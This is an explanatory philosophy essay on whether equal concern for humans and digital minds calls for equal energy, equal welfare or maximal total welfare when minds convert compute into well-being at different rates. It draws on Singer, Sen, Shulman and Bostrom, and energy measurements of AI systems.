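# Equal resources or equal welfare for minds that turn compute into well-being at different rates

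## The question, and an example with two minds

Egalitarians hold that a just society shows equal concern for each of its members, but they disagree about what members should have equal amounts of. Two candidates are income and happiness, which conflict because people get different amounts of happiness from the same income. For example, someone who needs dialysis gets less from an average salary than someone in good health. The conflict becomes much larger with digital minds, which run on computer hardware. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020) argued that some digital minds could draw far more well-being than any human from the same resources. They call such a being a super-beneficiary, a less pejorative name for the "utility monster" that the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974. Suppose that such a mind matters exactly as much as a human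 does, and that the two have to share a fixed supply of energy. What does equal concern for both require?

### Equal consideration of interests

The best-known statement of equal concern is in Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics* (third edition, 2011). Singer argues that anyone making a decision should give equal weight to the like interests of everyone it affects, so a pain of a given severity counts the same whoever has it. He treats equality as a rule about how to count interests, and the rule covers any being that has them. He doesn't base it on people being equal in some respect, because he doubts that they are equal in any morally significant way. People differ in intelligence, in their sense of justice and in how deeply they feel things.

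Equal weight is compatible with very unequal treatment. Singer points out in *All Animals Are Equal* that concern for children may require teaching them to read, while concern for pigs may require only other pigs, enough food and room to run. The inequality is starker when resources are scarce. In a case from *Practical Ethics*, a rescuer with two shots of morphine finds two earthquake victims, one in agony with a crushed leg and one in slight pain from a gashed thigh. After one shot, the victim with the crushed leg is still in more pain than the other and would gain more from the second shot, so she should get both.

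That result brings the two victims closer together in how they feel, but Singer gives another case where the gap widens. Victim A has lost a leg and is about to lose a toe from the remaining one. Victim B is about to lose a leg. The rescuer has supplies for only one of them. A leg matters more than a toe, so equal consideration favours B, who was already better off and ends up further ahead. Singer accepts this and describes the principle as a minimal one. In *A Basis for (Interspecies) Equality*, Ingmar Persson (1993) objected that the help would go to the better-off party however well off that party already was, and however slight the difference in benefit. He thought this was out of keeping with a principle of equality. In his view, justice calls for humans and the other great apes to have lives that are equally valuable to those who live them.

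Singer and Persson can agree that every interest deserves equal weight and still divide the supplies differently. An allocation also depends on how much each party stands to gain and on a rule for combining interests. Singer adds them up. But a being has an interest in its life as a whole going well, not only in the next dose of morphine. Someone who gives equal weight to these whole-life interests will want to make lives go equally well, and has no particular reason to add the interests up.

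### Equality of what?

In *Equality of What?*, the Stanford lecture that gave the debate its name, the economist Amartya Sen (1979) showed why this ambiguity is easy to miss. Suppose several people share a cake, and each gains less utility (Sen's word for welfare here) from every further slice. Moving cake to whoever would gain more from the next crumb raises the total, until the next crumb would do everyone the same amount of good. If they all turn cake into utility in the same way, they then have equal slices and equal total utility. Someone who cares only about the sum will therefore divide the cake the same way as someone who cares only about equal lives. Sen called this "egalitarianism by serendipity".

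It ends as soon as people differ. In Sen's example, one person has a disability and gets half the utility that another, a "pleasure-wizard", gets from any given income. Maximising total utility means giving the wizard more income, so the disabled person has less money and also benefits less from each unit of it. Sen concluded that giving equal weight to equal interests does not tell us whether to look at what people would gain from a little more or at how they are doing overall, and that it would be a mistake to look at only one. He did not think equal goods were the solution either, since people differ so much in what goods do for them. He suggested equalising basic capabilities, such as being able to move about or to feed oneself properly.

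Ronald Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, separated treating people equally in some particular respect from treating them as equals. Everyone in the debate wants the latter, and they disagree about which respect matters for it. Four answers are especially relevant to minds with different conversion rates, where a mind's conversion rate is the welfare it gets from one unit of energy:

- Equality of resources, Dworkin's own view, requires equal shares of resources, suitably measured.
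- Equality of welfare requires that lives go equally well.
- Equal opportunity for welfare, which Richard Arneson proposed and G. A. Cohen broadened to cover other advantages, requires equally good prospects and leaves people to answer for their later choices.
- Equal weight for each unit of welfare, the utilitarian answer, requires sending resources wherever they do the most good.

### Welfare, and a unit that both minds use

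Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers usually sort accounts of it into three families, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* does. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire or preference theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, perhaps knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a being in a way that doesn't depend entirely on what it feels or wants.

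Most philosophers assume that the same theory of welfare is correct for every being that has welfare. Some think humans and nonhumans need different theories. Any numerical comparison between a human's welfare and a digital mind's depends on the majority assumption, since it is hard to see what could make 100 units of one thing equal to 100 units of something else.

A mind's conversion rate can also depend on which account of welfare is used. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) raises the possibility of digital minds with strong desires and few conscious experiences. A preference theorist might hold that such a mind gains a lot of welfare per unit of energy, while a hedonist might hold that it gains almost none.

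Whether any computer system has welfare is an open question. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing language agents do. These agents combine a large language model with a memory and the capacity to plan, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think their argument holds even if the agents are not conscious. They concede that most people, and perhaps most philosophers, would reject the idea. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious. The problem of sharing arises only if some digital minds have welfare, so we will assume that some do.

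The comparison also needs a resource that both kinds of mind consume. Digital minds use compute, the processing that hardware performs, while humans need food and housing. Energy goes into all of these, and Shulman and Bostrom use it in their own comparison. They say that if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, there would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce. On those figures, which are illustrative rather than estimated, one month of human life takes as much energy as 120 months of digital life. Sustaining either kind of mind also takes other scarce resources, such as chips, land and labour, so a unit of energy is best read as standing for the whole bundle.

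### 101 units of energy

Let H be a human and D a digital mind, with 101 units of energy to divide between them. H gets 1 unit of welfare from each unit of energy, and D gets 100. Both start with zero welfare and have no other source of it. Returns are constant, so for each of them the hundredth unit of energy adds as much welfare as the first.

Equal energy means 50.5 units each. For equal welfare, let H have *x* units of energy and D the remaining 101 − *x*. Their welfare is the same when *x* = 100(101 − *x*), so H gets 100 units and D gets 1. Total welfare is greatest when D gets all 101 units, because each unit of energy moved from H to D lowers H's welfare by 1 and raises D's by 100.

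| | Energy to H | Energy to D | Welfare of H | Welfare of D | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal energy | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 5,050 | 5,100.5 |
| Equal welfare | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Greatest total welfare | 0 | 101 | 0 | 10,100 | 10,100 |

Because D converts energy into welfare so efficiently, it gets the whole budget if the aim is the greatest total welfare, and less than a hundredth of the budget if the aim is equal welfare. If the aim is equal energy, D's efficiency doesn't affect its share. The same efficiency can therefore be a reason to give D more, a reason to give it less, or no reason for either, and people who care about H and D equally could defend any of the three. The table has no row for equal opportunity for welfare because that view depends on two facts missing from the description of H and D: whether H could have had a better conversion rate, and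 whether H is responsible for its poor one.

The gap in conversion rates causes all of this disagreement. If D's rate were 1, like H's, equal energy and equal welfare would both give each mind 50.5 units of energy, and total welfare would be 101 however one divided the energy. If D's rate is *r*, equal welfare gives D 101/(1 + *r*) units, so D's share shrinks as its rate rises. D gets 50.5 units at a rate of 1, 10.1 at a rate of 9, and 1 at a rate of 100.

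Constant returns are the least realistic part of the example. As Singer observes, an extra 50 grams of rice a day matters enormously to someone living on 200 grams and hardly at all to someone who has a kilo. Because of this declining marginal utility, people who want the greatest total welfare usually favour fairly equal incomes among humans. The example leaves out this reason for equality to isolate the effect of the conversion rates. Including declining returns might not help H much. D's return on energy would have to fall by 99 per cent, from 100 to 1, before maximising total welfare could mean giving H any energy. The zero point is also artificial, because a human with no energy starves, whereas zero here means only a life that is neither good nor bad for the one living it.

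### Two kinds of objection

Each division in the table is open to criticism, and a distinction from Cohen (1989), *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, helps sort the criticisms. An egalitarian objector to equalising welfare argues that treating people equally means making them equal in something else. A non-egalitarian objector argues that some other value limits how far anyone should go in equalising welfare, and may well accept that welfare is the right thing to equalise within those limits. Cohen's examples of non-egalitarian objections include the intrusive inspections the state would need to find out how happy everyone was, and the cathedrals that nobody could maintain if relieving misery always came first. Cohen granted that equalising resources might take less prying, and that this would be a reason to prefer it, but neither objection shows that equalising welfare is the wrong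 way to treat people equally. Such objections damage only the strong claim that people should be as equal in welfare as possible. They don't refute the weaker claim that people should be as equal in welfare as other values permit, whereas a sound egalitarian objection defeats both claims.

Cohen applied the distinction to people he called bad converters, who need twice the usual resources to reach the usual level of welfare. One of them shops at Fortnum's, an expensive London store, because he is too lazy to walk to the street market. Another has kidney failure and spends half of her double share on dialysis. Cohen thought that making everyone else pay for the shopper's laziness distributes burdens unfairly, so the objection to it is egalitarian. He allowed that it could also be right to object to paying for the dialysis because it lowers everyone else's welfare too much. But he counted that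 objection as non-egalitarian, since keeping total welfare high at the expense of kidney patients does not distribute anything more equally.

H converts energy into welfare much less efficiently than D. Under equal welfare, H gets 100 units of energy and D gets one, and total welfare is 200 when it could have been 10,100. The objection that D is entitled to as much energy as H is egalitarian, while the objection that 9,900 units of welfare are lost seems to be non-egalitarian, of the same type as the complaint about dialysis.

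A utilitarian would dispute that classification. The philosopher R. M. Hare and the economist John Harsanyi, both of whom Sen discusses, held that treating everyone's interests equally means maximising total welfare. To give H a unit of energy that would have done D a hundred times as much good is to treat a unit of D's welfare as worth at most a hundredth of a unit of H's. If Hare and Harsanyi are right, the complaint about the missing welfare is a complaint about unequal treatment after all, and D has the grievance.

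## Why minds may differ in welfare per unit of energy

In the example of H and D, the digital mind is simply assumed to get 100 times as much welfare as the human from each unit of energy. Shulman and Bostrom think such gaps will become possible in practice. They describe nine ways digital minds could gain more welfare than humans from the same resources, and argue that at least one is likely to work because there are so many.

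Most of the nine fit a simple formula. A mind's conversion rate is the welfare it gets in a calendar year divided by the energy it uses in that year. If welfare builds up over time, that comes to:

(experienced time per year × welfare per unit of experienced time) ÷ energy per year

A mind can have a higher rate than a human by using less energy, experiencing more time in the same year, or gaining more welfare from each moment. These advantages multiply, so a mind that used a tenth of H's energy and gained ten times as much welfare from each hour would already have D's rate of 100.

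| Path | What would be different | Accounts of welfare on which it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | There are more minds | Most |
| Cost of living | A year of life takes fewer resources | Almost all |
| Subjective speed | A mind lives through more time each year | Most |
| Hedonic skew | Pleasure fills more of a life | Mainly hedonism |
| Hedonic range | The best pleasures are more intense | Mainly hedonism |
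| Inexpensive preferences | Desires are easy to satisfy | Mainly desire theories |
| Preference strength | Desires are stronger | Mainly desire theories |
| Objective goods | Lives contain more knowledge, friendship or achievement | Objective-list theories |
| Mind scale | Minds have whatever size is most efficient | Most |

### Minds that cost less to run

Lower living costs could let digital minds get more welfare from the same resources even if a year of digital life were no better than a year of human life, so this path assumes the least about welfare. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a digital mind to eventually cost much less than the upkeep of a human brain and body. Comforts should be cheaper too, since a virtual house costs less than a real one. Software also doesn't age, fall ill or suffer from bad weather. On their illustrative figures for human and digital upkeep, a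 digital mind no happier than H would have a conversion rate of 120.

David Mathers (2022), in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, complained that the original paper barely argues for this claim and cites nothing to support it. He found only a remark that hardware will get cheaper, which he took as a reference to Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more computing power for the same money. He suspected that people who speculate about the far future often make the same assumption without checking it.

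Mathers also objected to including reproductive capacity. Anyone with spare hardware can copy a digital mind in moments, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans. Their numbers would strengthen their claims as a group, but a billion copies of D would use a billion times as much energy as D, and each would still get 100 units of welfare from each unit of energy. Mathers allowed that Shulman and Bostrom may have put the passage in the wrong part of their paper.

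He is right about the energy that minds use once they exist, but copying can also reduce the energy needed to produce each one. Every human needs years of upbringing, whereas a developer trains a model once and then copies it. Training the final version of xAI's Grok 4 took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). If all that energy went into producing a single mind, that mind would convert energy into welfare very inefficiently, but with a million copies, each one's share is about a day and a half of one American's use. Copying could also reduce welfare per unit of energy. Shulman and Bostrom expect commercial pressure to delete outdated minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. If death is bad in itself, and not only because it cuts a good life short, a series of brief lives contains less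 welfare than one long life of the same total length.

### More experienced time in a year

Computer chips run at clock speeds millions of times higher than the firing rates of neurons. Shulman and Bostrom infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than humans. They say that if such a mind lives through a thousand years in one calendar year, its gain should be measured over the thousand years.

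The economist Robin Hanson estimates that doubling a mind's speed would take close to double the hardware, up to speeds well beyond human speed. If energy use rises in step with hardware, doubling the speed would roughly double both the mind's welfare per year and its energy use, so its welfare per unit of energy would stay about the same.

A human with plenty of money soon runs out of purchases that make much difference, and can't buy an extra year of experience within the same calendar year. A digital mind can keep buying more experienced time by running faster, at a nearly constant price until it approaches the limits of the technology. Constant returns were the least realistic assumption in the example of H and D. They are fairly plausible over a wide range for a mind that can use energy to run faster, but they remain implausible for H.

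### More from each moment

Natural selection shaped human pleasures to promote reproduction, and it also limited them. Food gives less pleasure as hunger fades, boredom and tolerance reduce most other pleasures, and only a few people can enjoy high status at once. Shulman and Bostrom call the resulting balance of pleasure and pain a hedonic skew, and think designers of digital minds could shift it far towards pleasure. Humans might shift theirs too, but that could require brain surgery or elaborate drugs, and a large enough change might turn someone into a different person.

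Mathers doubted that a mind which never tired of a pleasure could function, since it might repeat the same experience forever. A hedonist could still think its life superb. But on some objective-list theories the best lives contain a balance of different goods, and a mind that never got bored with one would have no reason to move on to the others, so it could convert resources into welfare less efficiently than a human does. Mathers raised a similar worry about minds built to excel at friendship, knowledge or virtue, because maximising one of these might crowd out the rest. Shulman and Bostrom mention a proposal by David Pearce that may avoid the problem, which is to re-engineer minds to run on "gradients of bliss" instead of on pleasure and pain. Such a mind could move on while still enjoying itself, because it expected to enjoy the next thing more.

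A more speculative idea about hedonic range is that digital minds could feel pleasures stronger than any a human brain can produce. The argument for it is that natural selection would favour making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating adds nearly as much to its reproductive success per second. An engineer could instead build a mind whose pleasures were as good as those pains are bad. This is a reasonable argument for pleasures that match human agony, but not for anything beyond that, which Shulman and Bostrom raise only as a possibility. Mathers was sceptical that maximum intensity can differ between conscious minds at all, a doubt that depends on how anyone could compare them.

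On desire theories of welfare, the method that uses the least energy is to build a mind that wants very little. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are desires that at least fourteen stars exist and that someone press a particular red button at least once. A mind could have these desires on very little hardware and, on some views of desire, without being conscious. Some desire theorists would exclude such desires, as they exclude an obsession with counting blades of grass. Shulman and Bostrom reply that designers could instead choose desires for love, knowledge and achievement and satisfy them in virtual reality. Whether a mind built to be content with little should also receive little is a question of justice that its efficiency doesn't settle.

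Stronger desires are harder to make sense of. Economists usually represent an agent's preferences by a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent always chooses the gamble with the highest expected number. Multiplying all the numbers by a thousand doesn't change the agent's choices, so we can't tell from choices alone whether one agent wants things a thousand times as much as another. Comparing them requires a further assumption. One proposal gives each agent's preferences equal weight, which would rule out most super-beneficiaries of this type. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count for as much as a complex mind. Mathers pointed out that they give little reason to expect superhumanly strong desires, and this path is probably the weakest of the nine.

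Objective goods look more promising, at least when each is considered separately. A digital mind could start with extensive moral knowledge and never do wrong, sustain more and deeper friendships than a human has time for, and pursue elaborate projects without losing motivation.

### The size of a mind

A larger mind uses more energy and may also have more welfare. It has more welfare per unit of energy than a smaller mind if welfare grows faster with size than energy use does. Suppose that energy use is proportional to size. If welfare grows only with the square root of size, a mind 100 times as large as another has 10 times its welfare. The same energy could run 100 of the small minds, which together would have 10 times the welfare of the large one. If the large mind instead has 1,000 times the welfare of a small one, the 100 small minds together would have only a tenth of its welfare.

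Shulman and Bostrom reason that if a mind's welfare grows more slowly than the resources it uses, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most total welfare, and insects may already have more capacity for welfare than all of humanity. If welfare grows faster than resource use, a few giant minds would produce the most. Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only if there were a threshold or a kink in the relationship at about our size. They find that coincidence a little suspicious, though less so on theories that tie welfare to human nature.

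*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* reports that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. A human cerebral cortex has about 1,230 times as many neurons as a mouse's and uses about 1,230 times as much energy. Nobody knows the ratio of human to mouse welfare, but if it is less than 1,230, a human gets less welfare from each unit of cortical energy than a mouse does.

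The human brain might not produce the most welfare per unit of energy, even if human size were ideal for doing so. Much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else. A digital mind without that visual processing might have as much welfare as a human and use less energy.

### Energy use in brains and data centres

An adult brain uses about 400 kilocalories a day, or roughly 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* puts the figure at about 15 watts. AI companies and outside researchers have published energy figures for inference, the computation a trained model does when someone uses it. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the energy used to answer prompts to Google's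 Gemini assistant, including idle machines and cooling but not training. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimated the energy per query for models with more than 200 billion parameters. Ostrovsky's figure for a short message to a free chatbot includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the energy used by a whole server while a model with 27 billion parameters worked on software problems.

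| | Energy (watt-hours) | How long it would run a 20-watt brain |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | 43 seconds |
| Ordinary query to a large model | 0.31 | 56 seconds |
| 100-word message, with a share of development | 0.6 | under 2 minutes |
| Long reasoning query | 3.91 | 12 minutes |
| Coding task by an agent | 830 | 42 hours |

The server in the last row drew 1,406 watts on average, as much as 70 human brains. This supports Mathers's doubts that digital minds could live on few resources less than it seems to, because a human needs energy for more than a brain. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so the whole body uses around 100 watts, and a person also needs housing, heating and transport. Ostrovsky puts an average American household's energy use at about 29,000 watt-hours a day, or 1,200 watts on average, which is close to what the server drew.

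The comparison also depends on how many minds the server is running. When Luo and colleagues had the same machine answer ordinary chat prompts, it handled up to about 20 at a time on 1,375 watts, or roughly 69 watts each. If each conversation were a separate mind, it would need more power than a human brain and less than a human body. But counting minds is hard because, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* notes, one model on one cluster of chips might play a hundred different virtual friends.

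The energy needed for a given computation is also falling quickly. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy for a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, and Oviedo and colleagues expect further reductions of 8 to 20 times from foreseeable improvements. But minds won't necessarily use less energy as a result. Ostrovsky observes that developers have used the savings to build much larger models.

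All these figures measure the energy used for computation, but a conversion rate also needs an amount of welfare. Prompts, tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and coding tasks are units of output, and no one knows how much welfare accompanies any of them. Energy use can also change while the output stays the same. Luo and colleagues found that the coding agent used 63 times as much energy per token as the same model did when serving many chats at once. Some of that gap came from the extra work of rereading a growing record of the task, and some came from waiting for other programs. But even with ordinary chats, energy per token fell by two-thirds when the server went from one request a second to sixteen. If the model had any welfare, it seems very unlikely that sharing a server would also cut its welfare per token by two-thirds.

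Energy use is a poor guide to how well a mind's life is going even for brains, the one kind of mind that everyone agrees has welfare. According to *The restless brain*, taking on a task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5 per cent above its resting level. A brain probably uses about as much energy in a wonderful hour as in a dull one.

A system without welfare has a conversion rate of zero, however little energy it uses, and philosophers disagree about whether any present AI system has welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some language agents do. Derek Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* calls digital minds "largely hypothetical" for now. Shiller thinks current systems could matter morally in their own right only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way.

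### What researchers expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about the future of computer systems with subjective experience. They recruited through research groups on digital minds, academic networks and AI policy organisations. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad warn that this sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds likely or important. Even so, the median respondent put the chance that such minds would exist by the end of 2025 at only 4.5 per cent, rising to 20 per cent by 2030.

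For one question, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then estimated what share of all digital minds' welfare, ten years after its creation, would belong to those with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. Welfare capacity is how much welfare a being can gain or lose. The most common answer was zero and the median was 7.5 per cent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 23.1 per cent. One respondent reasoned that if even a few such minds existed, they might account for nearly all welfare, which helps to explain the split.

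The sceptics doubted that anyone could build such a mind within ten years, or that welfare would keep pace with computing power. Some questioned whether "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything. Those who took the possibility seriously saw no obvious limit to a digital mind's welfare, and suggested that humans may already have a similarly greater capacity for welfare than insects.

These answers are weaker evidence about conversion rates than they may appear. A mind with 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare is no more efficient than a human if it also needs 1,000 times the energy, and a mind with an ordinary capacity could be a super-beneficiary if it ran on very little energy. Some respondents doubted that companies would build enormous minds because many small, cheap systems would be more profitable. Even if that makes them rarer, it doesn't suggest that minds will be inefficient.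 The answers are also limited to ten years, while Shulman and Bostrom's prediction is about technological maturity, which could be much further off.

Respondents leaned slightly towards expecting the welfare of digital minds to be positive overall, but a fifth expected it to be negative, citing reasons such as suffering during training and designers who care only about performance. If extra energy only prolongs a mind's bad life, the conversion rate is negative, and someone trying to maximize total welfare would give that mind as little energy as possible.

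## Equal weight for every unit of welfare

A utilitarian who gives D all 101 units of energy can deny that this favours D. A unit of welfare counts the same in a human as in a digital mind, and D gets the energy only because each unit of energy produces 100 times as much welfare in D as in H. If H had the higher conversion rate, H would get all the energy.

John Stuart Mill thought the principle of utility would be meaningless unless equal amounts of happiness counted equally, whoever had them. He credited Jeremy Bentham with the slogan "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Guidi's *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one* identifies the slogan with the equal consideration of interests that Singer defends, and adds that for Bentham a larger amount of happiness counts for proportionately more. Bentham also wrote that everyone has an equal right to all the happiness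 their nature is capable of. With this budget, H is capable of 101 units of welfare and D of 10,100.

Bentham nevertheless thought that wealth does the most good when people have roughly equal amounts of it. As Guidi shows, that conclusion depends on assuming that people have equal capacities for happiness. Bentham made the assumption because he thought that nobody could measure the differences and that no other general assumption would be closer to the truth. The economist Francis Edgeworth dropped it in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), where he imagined handing out wealth in small increments, each to whoever would get the most pleasure from it. People with the greatest capacity for pleasure receive wealth first, until their gains shrink so much that someone else would get more pleasure from the next increment. They end up with more than others, except in a famine, when Edgeworth expected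 the shares to be equal.

He also believed that capacity for pleasure rises with evolution, and concluded that the "most advanced" people should advance most. Such claims are easy to make and hard to check, so there is good reason to keep Bentham's assumption among humans. That reason doesn't help H, because D's greater capacity is part of the example.

### The utility monster

Nozick thought that beings like D embarrass utilitarians. His utility monsters gain far more from any sacrifice than the victims lose, so maximising total welfare seems to require sacrificing everyone to them. Shulman and Bostrom accept that if super-beneficiaries already existed, a simple utilitarian would have to say that humans ought to hand over all their resources and perish once no longer useful.

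A utility monster doesn't have to be extremely well off. A utilitarian allocates each unit of energy by the difference it would make, and a unit could make the biggest difference to someone who is doing terribly. This counters the reply that nobody can really imagine such a creature. Derek Parfit, for instance, found it hard to picture a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life.

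Richard Yetter Chappell (2021), in *Negative Utility Monsters*, describes a being that can't die and has been in agony for an extremely long time. Anything that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of torture. Chappell thinks it very plausible that the being should get all of any unowned resources. He finds it less obvious that humans should give up what they already own, and die as a result, but he considers that view defensible too. People who reject it may just be favouring whoever started with the resources.

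This is a good answer to anyone who thinks one individual's interests could never outweigh everyone else's. It is less convincing in D's case, because D isn't suffering. Two units of energy give D 200 units of welfare, more than H could get from the whole budget, and a utilitarian still gives D the other 99. Chappell suggests that anyone who still objects to Nozick's monster may simply think that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. He regards that as a familiar disagreement among moral theories, not a special problem for utilitarians, but it is also what H and D disagree about.

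Shulman and Bostrom argue that "most reasonable views" are vulnerable to utility monsters to some degree. Someone who believes in strong property rights can object to taking H's possessions and giving them to D. But state aid and unowned natural resources have to go to somebody, and D could have the stronger claim because it would benefit more. Mathers also thought non-utilitarian theories might oblige people to give away their own resources, since at least one philosopher has argued that contractualists must be as generous as utilitarians. He guessed that this duty wouldn't extend to super-beneficiaries, because they probably wouldn't die or suffer badly without the help.

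How vulnerable a view is to the utility monster objection depends on whether it treats a larger benefit as a stronger claim. Under equal welfare, D receives only one unit of compute because it is so efficient, so it is not a utility monster, although a billion copies of D might be.

### How returns change the answer

So far, we have assumed that the hundredth unit of energy does each mind as much good as the first. The table drops that assumption. Its figures are new calculations for H and D, not taken from the literature. *E* is the energy a mind receives, and each row shows the division of energy that gives the greatest total welfare. The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount every time energy doubles. In the rows that use it, H needs one unit of energy for a life that is neither good nor bad.

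| H's welfare | D's welfare | Energy to H | Energy to D | H ends with | D ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E* | 100*E* | 0 | 101 | 0 | 10,100 |
| √*E* | 100√*E* | 0.01 | 100.99 | 0.1 | 1,005 |
| ln *E* | 100 ln *E* | 1 | 100 | 0 | 461 |
| ln *E* | ln(100*E*) | 50.5 | 50.5 | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| 1 − 1/*E* | 1 − 1/(100*E*) | 91.8 | 9.2 | 0.989 | 0.999 |

If returns diminish, total welfare is greatest when a little more energy would benefit both minds equally, as with Sen's cake. If welfare grows with the square root of energy, the gain from a little more is proportional to the mind's rate divided by the square root of the energy it already has. The gains are equal when the square root of D's energy is 100 times the square root of H's, so D gets 10,000 times as much energy. If welfare grows with the logarithm of energy, the gain is proportional to the rate divided by the energy itself, so D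 gets 100 times as much.

In the fourth row, D's efficiency multiplies its energy before the returns diminish. Since ln(100*E*) equals ln 100 + ln *E*, with the same energy D is always about 4.6 units of welfare better off than H, but an extra unit of energy would help each of them equally. A utilitarian therefore divides the energy equally. In the last row, neither mind can have more than 1 unit of welfare. D gets very close to that limit with little energy, so most of the budget does more good for H.

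Edgeworth distinguished two advantages. One person may get more pleasure than another from the same wealth, and may also gain more from the same increase in wealth. He noted that a person can have one advantage without the other, and that the second is what matters for dividing wealth. A mind that feels everything 100 times as intensely as H has both. A mind that needs a hundredth of the compute H needs for the same comforts may have only the first, in which case a utilitarian has no reason to give it more.

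Chappell gives a reason to doubt that some digital minds could avoid diminishing returns by using extra resources to run faster and experience more time. It would be foolish to give up a guaranteed 50 more years of good life for an even chance of 100 years or immediate death, but the two options would be equally attractive if 100 good years were worth twice as much as 50. He suggests that a normal lifespan is long enough to complete the projects that matter most to someone, so further years add less.

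But returns diminish only within a single life. In the fourth row, the 50.5 units that go to D could run about 1,850 copies of D with a welfare of about 1 each, for a total welfare of about 1,850 instead of 8.5. Another unit of energy would run about 37 more copies, whereas H's last unit adds only 0.02 to H's welfare. A utilitarian who counts new lives as a gain would therefore take nearly all of H's energy.

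### The most efficient species

When the number of minds can change, the question is which kind to create. *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (O'Brien, 2024) examines this question for animals. Totalism is the view that one population is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. O'Brien calls the rate at which a species turns resources into welfare its efficiency of welfare production. A totalist with limited resources and no bias towards humans would create as many members as possible of the most efficient species.

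O'Brien uses mice as an example. A human eats about 1.8 kilograms of food a day, 600 times as much as a mouse, which eats 3 grams. Even if humans enjoyed a meal 100 times as much as mice do, the same amount of food would produce six times as much pleasure if it went to mice. O'Brien thinks the real difference in enjoyment is much smaller. The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that the gap between a chicken's best and worst feelings is a third as wide as a human's, and that a pig's is slightly over half as wide. O'Brien assumes a quarter for mice. That would make mice 150 times as efficient as humans at turning food into welfare, if both spent their time at similar points within their ranges.

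Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" is that a big enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Some of its defenders say that the Earth probably couldn't support so many humans, and that no government could or should control human reproduction to that extent. O'Brien replies that people already farm animals in the tens of billions and control their breeding. He finds it implausible that anyone ought to fill the world with happy mice, and counts this against totalism, though he grants that a committed totalist could accept that obligation.

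Digital minds might be more efficient still, but O'Brien doesn't think humanlike ones would get the resources. Animal brains are simpler, so he expects digital animals to produce welfare more efficiently than digital humans. This conclusion is premature, because nobody knows whether welfare or resource use falls faster as minds get smaller. Even so, D is no safer than H, because if someone invented a mind that got 101 units of welfare from each unit of energy, a utilitarian would give it everything and leave D with nothing.

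Mice are the most efficient species only on a simple hedonist account of welfare. If philosophy, great music and other distinctively human activities contribute far more to welfare than eating or play, humans could be the most efficient instead. These activities needn't be infinitely better, since every mouse needs some minimum of resources. O'Brien's totalist would then pave over the wilderness to make room for more humans. O'Brien dislikes that world too, because it has almost no other animals. A richer theory of welfare would also do little to help H if D could enjoy philosophy and music using less energy than H.

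### Group prioritarianism

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, tries to show that someone who cares only about welfare can still oppose replacing humanity. His idea is that a group's welfare adds less and less to the value of the world as the group gets better off:

value of the world = *g*(total welfare of humans) + *g*(total welfare of super-beneficiaries)

Here *g* is a curve that flattens as it rises. In Hong's example, super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much welfare from resources as humans do. If *g* is a square root, the best division gives humans about 0.1 per cent of all resources. If *g* is a logarithm, humans get half. With H and D's conversion rates of 1 and 100, the square root would give humans 1 unit of energy out of 101, and the logarithm would give them 50.5.

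The choice of curve can therefore change humanity's share by a factor of hundreds, and Hong picked the square root for simplicity. The choice of groups matters just as much, because if everyone belongs to a single group, nothing stops the super-beneficiaries from taking everything. Hong suggests separating groups by whatever explains large differences in welfare, which would distinguish humans from super-beneficiaries. But Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat, so this rule could also split digital minds into many groups. With a logarithmic curve, every group gets an equal share, so humanity would get 1 per cent if there were 99 groups of digital minds.

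Hong adds that we can't tell which groups matter without consulting our judgements about how to divide resources between them. That may be true, but it weakens the argument against replacement, because someone who doubts that humanity should have its own share can also doubt that humanity is one of the groups that matter.

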